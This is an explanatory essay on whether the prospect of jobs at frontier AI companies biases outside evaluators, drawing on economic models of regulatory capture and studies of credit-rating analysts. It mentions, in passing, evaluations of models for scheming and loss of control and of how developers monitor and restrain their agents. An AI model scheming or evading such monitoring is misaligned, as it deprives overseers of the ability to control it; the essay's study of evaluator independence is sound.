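# Future jobs at AI companies as a conflict of interest for AI evaluators and academics

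## Who evaluates frontier AI, and why a future job can be a conflict of interest

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People outside these companies test the models and review how safely the companies handle them, and governments, customers and the public rely on their findings. Many of these outsiders have skills the companies hire for, so they may later work for a company they now review. Critics worry that the prospect of a job leads them to soften their findings. No known study has measured this effect among AI evaluators, and most of the evidence comes from professions with a similar conflict, such as credit-rating analysts, financial regulators and patent examiners.

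### The outsiders

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. The most prominent is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In 2026 METR published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. Its president also gave written testimony to the US Senate. METR is funded by donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide.

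Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. In January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Unlike METR, it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

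Governments have their own testers. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes in November 2023; the British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe these two institutes and Japan's as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. They also report other analysts' criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking, among other things. Developers use the results to strengthen safeguards, and the government uses them to plan ahead. The American institute has focused more on standards.

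University researchers mostly write papers and build benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists academic groups among the main providers of evaluations and notes that regulators see results through public leaderboards, technical reports and audits. On some subjects, outsiders supply much of what the public knows. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

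Frontier models get little outside evaluation. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced who ran and who paid for every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some of them receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. The count covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses any testing that stayed private. But if only two or three outside teams evaluate a model, there are few other judgements to offset a lenient one by one person.

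### Five conflicts that are easy to confuse

A person has a conflict of interest when their task is to judge something and they also have a private stake that could bias their judgement. The conflict exists whether or not the stake changes the judgement. MIT (2017) accordingly refers to "the possibility of bias" in its policy on conflicts of interest in research, and makes prompt disclosure the basis for managing it. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict is therefore not an accusation. The evaluator may report exactly what a colleague without the conflict would have reported, but readers can't check whether that is so.

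The conflict of interest created by a possible future job is distinct from the revolving door and regulatory capture. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between an industry's companies and the bodies that oversee them. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. Either can happen without the other. For example, an overseer can be captured through its funding even if nobody changes jobs. Writers on AI use "revolving door" loosely. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critical blog post, applies it to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. One of his examples is a METR board member who used to advise Transluce, but this isn't the revolving door in the usual sense because both organisations are evaluators. The term does fit his example of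 the head of an organisation called Guidelight, who was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

An evaluator has a prospective employment conflict when they may later want to work for the company they are judging. At least one case has been reported, involving METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and links to the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR answered "No" to the employment question on the Forum's standard checklist. That answer was correct because the question covers only staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation.

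Past employment at an AI company creates a different incentive from the hope of a future job there. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment toward the old firm, and it is hard to predict which, but the firm has already paid them. Someone hoping for an offer is still waiting for the company's decision, and the company can read their evaluation before making it.

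People who hold equity in a company gain whenever it does well, whether or not the company knows or cares who helped. Equity is also comparatively easy to deal with, because shares leave a record and their owner can sell them or stay off the project. Apollo Research requires anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating to recuse themselves. AI companies can also hold stakes in evaluators. Anthropic invested in the evaluator Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 its competitor OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman, who points this out, adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

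Funding from a developer puts pressure on an evaluator's whole organisation, because losing the client can mean lost salaries even for staff who didn't work on the evaluation. Apollo accepts fees from developers but refuses any that depend on the outcome of the work. METR avoids the problem by relying on donations.

Even an evaluator who takes no company money needs the company's permission to see anything that is not public. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public gets to see. An organisation that fears it won't be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and that reason puts the same pressure on its whole staff that hope of a company job might put on one member. A mild report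 alone therefore cannot show whether fear of losing access, hope of a job, or neither influenced it.

A prospective job leaves much less trace than the other four. Contracts record fees and access, registers record shares, and a CV records past employers. But someone may want to work at Anthropic months before first emailing a recruiter, and may not have told anyone.

### Where an evaluator has room to choose

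Softening means making a finding milder than the evidence warrants, through choice of tests, thresholds, wording, timing or omission. It need not be deliberate. It could go unnoticed because evaluations leave quite a lot to judgement, though more at some steps than at others. Suppose a team has a few weeks to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out cyberattacks.

Evaluators begin by choosing tests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, reports that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A narrow set of tests can therefore produce an accurate, reassuring score that misses what matters. An expert who reads the list of tests may spot the gap. Decisions about whether to test further are harder to spot, and they depend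 on someone judging whether a result is concerning. In the tiered system AISI described, quick automated tests come first, and only a concerning or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, possibly followed by several weeks of probing by outside specialists.

Next the team has to draw the ability out of the model, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that fails a task at first may succeed after someone rewrites the instructions, changes its settings, trains it further, disables its safeguards or gives it better software tools. Evaluators probably have the most discretion at this stage. AISI wrote that it was a long way from being able to claim that it reaches the limit of what a model can do, and a team can't tell when it has tried hard enough if nobody knows that limit. Two more days of work might turn a failure into a success, but if the team stops early, its report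 will look just like a report on a weaker model.

AISI protects against this sort of drift mainly through preregistration. Before the team starts testing the model, it writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the kind of claims it expects to make. This limits drift considerably and removes most of the temptation to adjust the scoring afterwards. But for elicitation, the preregistration covers only the guidelines and not the final prompts and settings, presumably because no one can know those in advance, so the protection is weakest at the step where it would be most useful.

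Evaluators also judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the level of ability or risk at which a developer or government has said that it would act. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the wording of that judgment can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early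 warning threshold. METR could have left "not yet" unchallenged without getting any figure in its review wrong.

This review was part of the same assessment during which one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. A team trying to please the company would be unlikely to reach the review's conclusion, but this is only weak evidence that the talks did not influence it. Only one person was involved in the talks, and nobody can know what the team would have written if they had not taken place.

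Biased wording can exaggerate findings as well as soften them. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results about their models' capabilities to their own advantage, since a frightening model is also an impressive one. If so, an evaluator who wanted to please a developer might overstate what the model can do while going easy on the company's safeguards, and anyone checking for bias would have to look for both.

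The developer reads the evaluator's draft before publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. How hard an evaluator argues over each deletion depends on temperament and stamina as well as principle, and the argument happens in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the developer's right to redact be narrow and that evaluators keep editorial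 control, so that a company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Publication can range from a bare statement that a review occurred to a detailed report, and it can come early or late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. On that schedule, a small delay is enough to push bad news past the launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. *Audit Cards* (2025), which examined 24 evaluation reports on frontier systems, proposes that each report state who the auditors were, what access they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. This would help somewhat,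 since it could expose a missing test or a heavy redaction, but it would not show that evaluators could have spent two more days on elicitation.

### Why the question grew in 2026

Until 2026 most outside evaluation of frontier models was voluntary, and a lenient report misled only the people who chose to rely on it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Some of this duty is also becoming law, with Illinois requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A lenient audit under such a law could certify that a company complies when it doesn't. The laws will also increase the need for auditors, who will have to come from a field where the system cards suggest few outsiders do this work today.

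The other change is where evaluators work. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of the access its chief executive had promised. Charnock and colleagues define the right level of access by comparison with the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. An evaluator with that access spends weeks doing much the same work as the company's staff, alongside the people who would decide whether to hire them, so the assessment can serve as a very good job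 interview even if neither side intends it to.

Few people in the field see this as a reason to keep evaluators outside, because evaluators need to be inside a company to see how it monitors and restrains its own AI agents. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks all frontier companies to embed evaluators, and on stricter terms. It says that evaluators should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, and that at a minimum frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings. These minimum terms apply to organisations, so they do not cover job offers to individual evaluators.

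## What economic theory predicts about evaluators with future employers in view

The prospect of a job at an AI company gives an evaluator a reason to soften a report if the company rewards mild reports when it hires. If the company wants the most capable people it can find, the evaluator may do better by being rigorous, because a weak report is poor evidence of skill. Economists have modelled both cases, nearly always for government regulators whose possible future employer is a bank, utility or manufacturer. Their predictions apply to AI evaluators only as far as the models' assumptions do.

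### Softening as an unspoken bargain

The oldest of these models have three parties: a company, a principal who needs information about it, and a supervisor whose job is to get that information. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside such a hierarchy can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal. In AI, the supervisor would be the evaluator, and the principal would be a government or the public.

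In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model a regulated monopoly. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, and the agency that oversees it sometimes finds out. The agency can hide what it finds from Congress but can't forge evidence, so its only lie is to claim that it found nothing. When costs are low, that lie lets the company keep extra profit, some of which it would be willing to share with the agency. One way to share it is through jobs that agency officials hope to get later, which Laffont and Tirole consider more common than cash. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a later job that pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn an "implicit bribe".

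Rewarding the agency in this way is wasteful. For every dollar of value that reaches the agency, the company spends 1 + λ dollars, where λ covers the legal risk and the clumsiness of paying indirectly. The agency stays honest as long as

(1 + λ) × (the agency's bonus for revealing the evidence) ≥ the company's gain from hiding it.

Suppose hiding the evidence is worth $10 million to the company, and the company must spend $2 to deliver $1. Congress then has to offer a bonus of at least $5 million. Since bonuses are expensive, Congress also rewrites the company's contract so that the company gains less from hidden information. Nobody pays a bribe, so an investigator who looked only for corrupt deals would find none, but the public still bears the cost of the threat of collusion through the bonus and a less efficient industry.

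The hope of a future job can also bias an evaluator against AI companies. Laffont and Tirole's list of places where regulators hope to work includes public-interest law firms, and an AI evaluator who hoped to join a group campaigning against AI companies might want to overstate a danger. *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators* (Spiller 1990) models a regulator with several principals at once, and its subtitle ends with "Let Them Be Bribed". One reason a legislature might let them is that officials who expect a well-paid second career will accept a lower salary in the first.

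These arguments don't explain why the company would pay for leniency when it can't sign a contract to do so and already has what it wanted once the mild report is out. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, offer an explanation using a repeated game. In each round, an expert checks whether a product is unsafe, and the company may go ahead unless the expert reports evidence that it is. An expert who finds such evidence can sometimes hide it, at some personal sacrifice. The expert then leaves the agency, and the company decides what wage to offer.

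If this happens only once, the company offers the going rate whatever the report contained. The expert can foresee this and has no reason to hide anything. If it happens again and again, each new expert can look at how the company treated the previous ones. Paying a lenient expert well now buys leniency from the next, and a company that stops paying will face honest reports from then on. The largest premium over the going rate that the company can credibly promise is

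δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη).

Here G is the company's gain from going ahead, q is the chance that the product is unsafe, and η is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the company cares about the next round. The bargain works if the premium at least covers the expert's cost of hiding the evidence. With the values De Chiara and Schwarz use for their graphs (q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and a hiding cost of 0.5), the bargain works when δ is above about 0.23, so the company needn't be very patient. At δ = 0.9 the premium is about 2.8, more than five times the cost.

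The bargain depends on hiring being public. Later experts can't see a secret cash payment, so the company has no reason to honour a promise of one. A job is visible, and the company can innocently explain it by the person's skills. Nobody has to propose the bargain, because experts can see who got hired and draw their own conclusions. The bargain becomes harder to sustain if the truth tends to come out later, because the company may then lose its permission and the expert's reputation suffers.

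De Chiara and Schwarz prefer to bar only the experts who reported nothing unfavourable. Applied to AI, this rule would let evaluators join the company only if they had found a serious danger. It removes the reward for leniency while keeping some of the benefit of people moving between sectors. But De Chiara and Schwarz recognise that it can backfire if experts can forge damaging evidence, and that a company that badly wants to hire them may even take less care over safety. The risk of forgery looks serious for AI, where much of a finding depends on judgement. The rule would also punish honest evaluators who happened to be assigned a safe model.

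### Rigour as a job application

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, models a regulator who can build up expertise and may later work for the regulated company. The hope of a job can lead regulators to learn more, and the knowledge that industry values can also make them better at regulating. They may also regulate more aggressively to show the company how good they are.

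The argument from expertise holds only if the two jobs draw on the same skills. Toughness works as a signal only if the company has no easier way to judge ability and is willing to overlook the damage. It may well be willing, because by the time of hiring the harsh report is in the past, and turning away a good candidate won't undo it. The company has a reason to reject the candidate over the report only if it wants later evaluators to notice, which brings back the repeated game. Even in a repeated game, De Chiara and Schwarz find that the bargain is harder to sustain when nobody yet knows an official's ability and industry values the same talent that uncovers damaging evidence. An official who hides a finding loses the chance to demonstrate that talent.

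Che also raises the possibility that collusion can increase a regulator's effort. A regulator who hopes to profit from staying quiet about a problem must first find one. Such deals don't always succeed, so the public learns about some problems that nobody would otherwise have found. If this is right, evidence that someone investigated hard doesn't show that they reported everything they found.

*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) is about company investment rather than the accuracy of reports. If a utility's managers and regulators all serve the same few years, the managers have little incentive to invest. If their terms are staggered and regulators can later work in the industry, each side can respond to what the other did before, and the companies may perform better. This holds only where dealings continue. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a developer that opens more of its systems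 to evaluators it expects to keep working with. But the unspoken bargain, in which evaluators are lenient in the hope of later jobs, also depends on continuing dealings.

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models who becomes a regulator and leaves out biased reports. Workers are either high-skilled or low-skilled, and skill is equally useful in banking and regulation. Regulators get something besides pay, such as a sense of public purpose. In a version with two career stages, this extra benefit is training, so people who start as regulators are more likely to be high-skilled later. Banks pay more for success, so high-skilled regulators gain more than low-skilled ones by switching in mid-career. If the cost of switching is between those two gains, only the high-skilled regulators leave. If it is higher than both gains, nobody leaves, and if it is lower than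 both, everybody does.

Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts the "quid-pro-quo" hypothesis with one it calls "regulatory schooling". Under the schooling hypothesis, the best regulators may end up in banks without anyone having softened a finding. The training also has a drawback, according to Brezis, whose model of the revolving door results in too much "bureaucratic capital" (roughly, know-how about the bureaucracy itself) and slower economic growth.

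Bond and Glode conclude that closing the revolving door would make young regulators more expensive to hire, because the chance of a banking job later is part of what attracts them. They also conclude that when banking booms, regulatory agencies lose their most skilled people first and bankers misbehave more. If AI is similar, high pay at AI companies could weaken outside evaluation even if every report is honest, and conflict-of-interest rules would not fix that.

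### Capture without a job offer

All the models so far assume that people respond to rewards. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes cultural capture, in which shared identity, status and social ties influence regulators without any expected reward. Regulators tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, to adopt the views of people they look up to, and to avoid hurting people they will meet again. Kwak recounts a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up the US consumer finance regulator. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's existing regulator, which typically keeps staff on site at large firms.

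An embedded assessment puts AI evaluators in a similar position, though for weeks rather than years. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know many of them socially, where the industry has high status and a purpose regulators can share, and where the issues are technically hard. AI seems to fit these conditions fairly well. Someone who believes AI could be catastrophic may, perhaps correctly, see a company's safety team as colleagues working on the same problem.

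A ban on later employment might weaken this influence but would not remove it, because the influence works even on people who don't want to leave their jobs. Kwak suggests that tighter limits on the revolving door could reduce regulators' identification with industry, because fewer people would work on both sides during their careers. But companies that can no longer offer rewards would have more reason to rely on friendship and prestige. Unlike a regulator who favours an industry out of self-interest and would change sides for a better offer, one who has absorbed the industry's outlook can't easily tell where their opinions came from.

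The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always other explanations for a person's beliefs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators may simply have found the arguments for free markets convincing.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the models differ. Suppose a company would pay an evaluator $400,000 a year more than their present employer does, for four years, or $1.6 million more in total. If the chance of an offer is 20% after a strict report and 25% after a mild one, softening the report raises the evaluator's expected earnings by 5% of $1.6 million, or $80,000.

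The evaluator can expect $320,000 from the job prospect even after a strict report, so that amount gives no reason to soften the report. The incentive depends only on the difference between the chance of getting the job after a soft report and the chance after a strict one. If the company prefers rigorous people, the two percentages are reversed and softening costs the evaluator an expected $80,000. A bigger pay gap therefore strengthens the incentive but doesn't determine whether it favors a soft or a strict report.

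The risk to an evaluator's reputation reduces the gain from softening an evaluation. Suppose that exposure would cost the evaluator $1 million in lost work and standing. A 4% chance of exposure would then cut the expected gain from $80,000 to $40,000, and an 8% chance would eliminate it. The chance of exposure probably depends on how the evaluator softens the evaluation, since a missing test is easier to spot than elicitation that stopped too soon. Conscience also matters, and for many people it would outweigh all of these sums.

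A one-year cooling-off period would keep the evaluator at the old employer on the old salary for that year. If the company job would still last four years, softening is still worth $80,000, but a year later, which is about $76,000 today at a discount rate of 5%. If the opportunity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the evaluator plans to leave the industry then, the wait leaves only three years at $400,000, or $1.2 million, and softening is worth $60,000.

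A cooling-off period would do more if the company became less inclined over time to reward a mild report. If a year later the mild report added only two percentage points to the chance of a four-year job, softening the report would be worth $32,000. De Chiara and Schwarz give a reason to doubt that the company's inclination would weaken. A finite period doesn't by itself make the company less willing to keep its promise, because later experts are still watching whether it does. In their model, delay helps mainly by reducing the bonus needed to keep experts honest, and a badly chosen length can leave everyone worse off.

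Paying evaluators more might achieve as much as a cooling-off period. An evaluator who could stay would compare their salary with the AI company's offer, and a raise of $100,000 a year would narrow the gap to $300,000. Softening would then be worth $60,000, the same as under the more effective version of the cooling-off period. Brezis and Weiss argue that salary can't affect a regulator's decisions, because the regulator receives it whatever they decide, but that applies to an official whose term is about to end.

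### What each theory would leave in the records

The theories can be told apart, at least in principle, by whom an evaluator favours and when.

| Explanation | Judgements of the eventual employer | Judgements of other companies | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken bargain | Milder than the evidence warrants | Little change, unless they might also hire | Leniency rises as a move becomes likely |
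| Toughness as a signal | Rigorous | Rigorous too, if employers look at the whole record | Rigour is greatest while the evaluator is seeking a job |
| Investment in expertise | More rigorous | More rigorous | Rigour grows with experience |
| The skilled leave | No bias | No bias | Leavers were more skilled than stayers before they left |
| Cultural capture | Milder if contact was close | Milder wherever contact was close | Leniency grows with contact, even among people who never leave |

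Leniency towards only the future employer looks like the clearest sign of a bargain, but it can also come from a sincere opinion. A person who thinks that one company handles safety better than its rivals will write kinder reports about it and will also want to work there. Timing helps a little in telling the two apart, since a long-held opinion shouldn't become more generous in the last months before a move. But an opinion can also improve gradually and eventually lead the person to apply.

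Better evidence would come from a change in hiring unrelated to the evaluator. If a company froze recruitment and evaluators then became stricter with it, admiration for the company would be a poor explanation for their earlier leniency. Researchers have used recessions in this way to study patent examiners. Finding no leniency on average doesn't rule out a bargain, because some evaluators may be softening their judgments while others are showing off their rigour.

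It is also hard to decide what counts as lenient in AI evaluation. Leicht argues that frightening results can suit a developer. If so, a researcher who only counted alarming findings might mistake evaluations that favour the developer for rigorous ones. Scoring judgements of a model's abilities separately from judgements of the company's safeguards would be safer.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

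Several conditions for the unspoken bargain seem to hold. Dealings repeat, because developers release models often and return to the same outside evaluators, and hiring is visible because the field is small. The cost of hiding evidence may also be close to zero, since an evaluator who doesn't look quite hard enough can avoid finding a problem and so has no evidence to hide. In De Chiara and Schwarz's formula, a hiding cost near zero means that even a very impatient company could sustain the bargain. Some AI companies may be impatient, since a company that expects the next year or two to decide the race has less reason to care about the evaluators who come afterwards.

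Only a few companies offer the best-paid AI jobs, so an evaluator who offends one of them loses a large share of those jobs, and can hardly avoid judging a company they might want to join. But the companies also compete for staff, and a rival may gladly hire the person who embarrassed Anthropic or OpenAI. This competition gives evaluators some protection, unless every company prefers mild reports. It also tempts them to be too harsh on one company to please another.

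Embedded assessments weaken the signalling argument in particular. In Che's model, a regulator has to be tough to show the company how skilled they are, but the company can already see an embedded evaluator's skill. The evaluator could therefore impress the company's researchers by finding every problem in private, and please the company by saying little about those problems in public. Neither theory alone predicts this combination. An outsider who had only the published report would see that it was soft but couldn't tell that the evaluator was skilled, so records of what the evaluator told the company privately would be valuable evidence.

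The models also treat the company as a single person with a single aim, which is probably their least realistic assumption here. A communications department may want a quiet launch, while the head of a safety team wants to hire whoever found the worst flaw. If the safety team does the hiring, a sharp critic has a good chance of getting a job. Hiring critics would give evaluators a reason to be rigorous, though each hire would also leave the public with one fewer independent critic. Because the hires are public, they would influence later evaluators just as rewards for leniency would. If a company regularly recruited the people who wrote its harshest reports, later evaluators would learn that harsh reports can lead to jobs.

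## Studies of rating analysts, financial regulators and auditors

Credit-rating analysts offer the most direct test of whether job prospects make evaluators lenient or rigorous. Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Their ratings are public, several agencies often rate the same debt, and the agencies revise ratings that no longer fit. Analysts also leave to work for companies they have rated. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* reports a Wall Street Journal count of 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from S&P who had done so since January 2006. The 82 who left Moody's equalled 7.5% of its analysts at the time of the count, but they left over several years, so the yearly share was much smaller.

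### Two ratings of the same company

An analyst who gives a company a high rating and then takes a job there may have inflated the rating to win the company's favour, or the company may be a safe borrower. To distinguish between these explanations, *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares the analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company and tracks how the difference changes over time. The example below uses invented numbers to show the reasoning. Ratings come in steps called notches, and the table shows how many notches higher the analyst's rating is than another agency's.

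| Company rated | Two years before the move | Just before the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's future employer | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Other companies the analyst rates | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

Both agencies can see the future employer's profits and debts, so the gap between their ratings shouldn't depend on how safe the company is. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as one agency being more generous than the other, or the analyst always having thought well of this company. But a long-standing difference would already have shown up two years earlier, so it can't explain why the gap has since grown by a full notch. The gap also grew by 0.2 notches at the analyst's other companies, perhaps because the agency changed its methods. Subtracting that leaves an increase of 0.8 notches that only the future employer received.

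Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings. This is the pattern expected under the unspoken bargain. The ratings of future employers also became less informative about credit quality when compared with market-based measures. If the analysts had simply learned something good about the company that other agencies had missed, their ratings should have become more informative.

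The weakest part of the design is its use of other agencies' ratings as the benchmark. Analysts at those agencies may want to work for the same company, and if they are lenient too, the gap between the ratings understates the bias. The comparison also doesn't show whether a rating was a favour or a sincere change of mind, though investors who relied on it would be misinformed either way.

This comparison would be hard to run on AI evaluations today because it needs two outside teams to test the same model for the same ability with similar access. Frontier models get few outside evaluations, and those may cover different dangers. Even if two teams tested for the same ability, one might report a lower score because it was worse at elicitation, which a researcher could easily mistake for leniency.

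### Why banks hired the more accurate analysts

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied a different kind of debt and reached a more favourable view of the revolving door. Investment banks bundle loans, such as mortgages or student loans, into securities, and the bank that arranges their sale to investors is called the underwriter. Kempf followed 245 analysts at Moody's who together rated 24,406 of these securities from 2000 to 2009. According to Kempf's 2017 draft, 66 of the analysts went straight from Moody's to a prestigious investment bank.

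A single analyst can influence a rating even though a committee makes the final decision. The lead analyst meets the customer, decides what information to ask for, and proposes and defends a rating. Kempf cites an estimate by Fracassi, Petry and Tate that individual analysts explain 30% of the variation in ratings of the same company's bonds. This is relevant to AI evaluators because they also work in teams.

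Kempf measured accuracy by how far Moody's had moved a rating, up or down, after three years. A separate surveillance team makes these changes, so analysts couldn't keep their own ratings from being corrected. Because some loans are harder to rate than others, she compared analysts who had rated the same type of loan in the same half-year.

More accurate analysts were more likely to get a job at one of the banks. On average, an analyst had about a 7% chance of joining one by the end of the following half-year, and each extra notch of accuracy was associated with a chance 1.1 percentage points higher. Kempf's headline figure of a 78% higher chance is for an analyst about five notches more accurate than colleagues rating similar products, a very large difference given that the average revision was 2.7 notches. The result also holds when Kempf measures accuracy by investors' actual losses, though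 the statistical evidence is weaker over three years than over five. Agencies had inflated many ratings of this sort of debt before the 2008 financial crisis, so the more accurate analysts were probably, in large part, those who gave lower ratings.

Banks might have hired analysts who were already good, in which case the prospect of a job did not improve the ratings. To test this, Kempf looked for changes in job prospects that were unrelated to an analyst's ability. The 2017 draft uses 18 cases in which a new bank entered the market for one type of loan, such as student loans. Afterwards, the accuracy of analysts who rated that type of loan improved by about one notch relative to analysts who rated other types. The improvement came from the analysts who were most likely to switch careers, which makes it harder to attribute to a general change in that loan market.

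Kempf's own summary of the published article (2019) describes a second test, based on an analyst's colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products. When those colleagues left for banks, the analyst became more likely to leave too. The two tests imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This is the strongest evidence in finance that the prospect of a job can make an evaluator work harder.

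In the draft, Kempf also concludes that the revolving door is unlikely to have been a major cause of the bad ratings before the crisis. That is harder to show, because everyone in her sample worked at Moody's. If they had all raised their ratings slightly to stay on good terms with the banks, comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. The arrival of new banks partly addresses this, since analysts became more accurate when their job prospects improved. But that shows only the effect of somewhat better prospects, because everyone in the sample already had some.

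### Favours on a few deals, effort on the rest

Kempf's findings conflict less with those of Cornaggia and colleagues than it seems, because she also found favours when she looked at the deals of the bank that did the hiring. She compared Moody's rating of each deal with the average of S&P's and Fitch's ratings of the same deal. Analysts who gave higher ratings than the other agencies did not have better job prospects in general, but they were more likely to soon join the bank that had underwritten the deal. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector* adds that analysts' ratings of their future employer became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

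Even these banks seem to have cared more about accuracy than generosity. In the draft, the effect of generosity is 3.0 and that of accuracy is 12.1 on a common scale. The effect of generosity is therefore about a quarter of the size, which doesn't seem negligible, though Kempf calls it "several magnitudes smaller". The estimate for generosity also rests on very few people. Half of the 66 analysts who went to banks had rated their future employer at some point, but only 14 had done so in their last year.

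An analyst can favour one bank in their ratings and still become more accurate overall. Suppose an analyst rates 50 deals a year and would normally be wrong by two notches on each. Hoping for a bank job, the analyst works harder and is wrong by only 1.5 notches on 48 of them. On the other two, which come from the bank they most want to join, they add a notch and are wrong by 2.5. The average error for the year falls to 1.54 notches. Anyone who looked only at that average would rightly conclude that the revolving door had improved the ratings, but would miss that investors who bought those two deals were misled.

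Kempf's model of the extra effort builds on Che's argument that employers who hire on performance encourage it. Analysts increase their effort, *e*, until

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU.

Analysts work harder until the burden of a little more effort equals the amount by which it raises their chance of a bank job, multiplied by what the job is worth to them. If banks hire everyone above a certain standard, extra effort matters most to analysts near that standard, and it raises the chance of a job most when banks hire half of all analysts. Banks hired far fewer than half of the analysts at Moody's, so more bank jobs meant more effort. If banks were already hiring most analysts, more jobs would reduce effort, because most analysts would be hired anyway.

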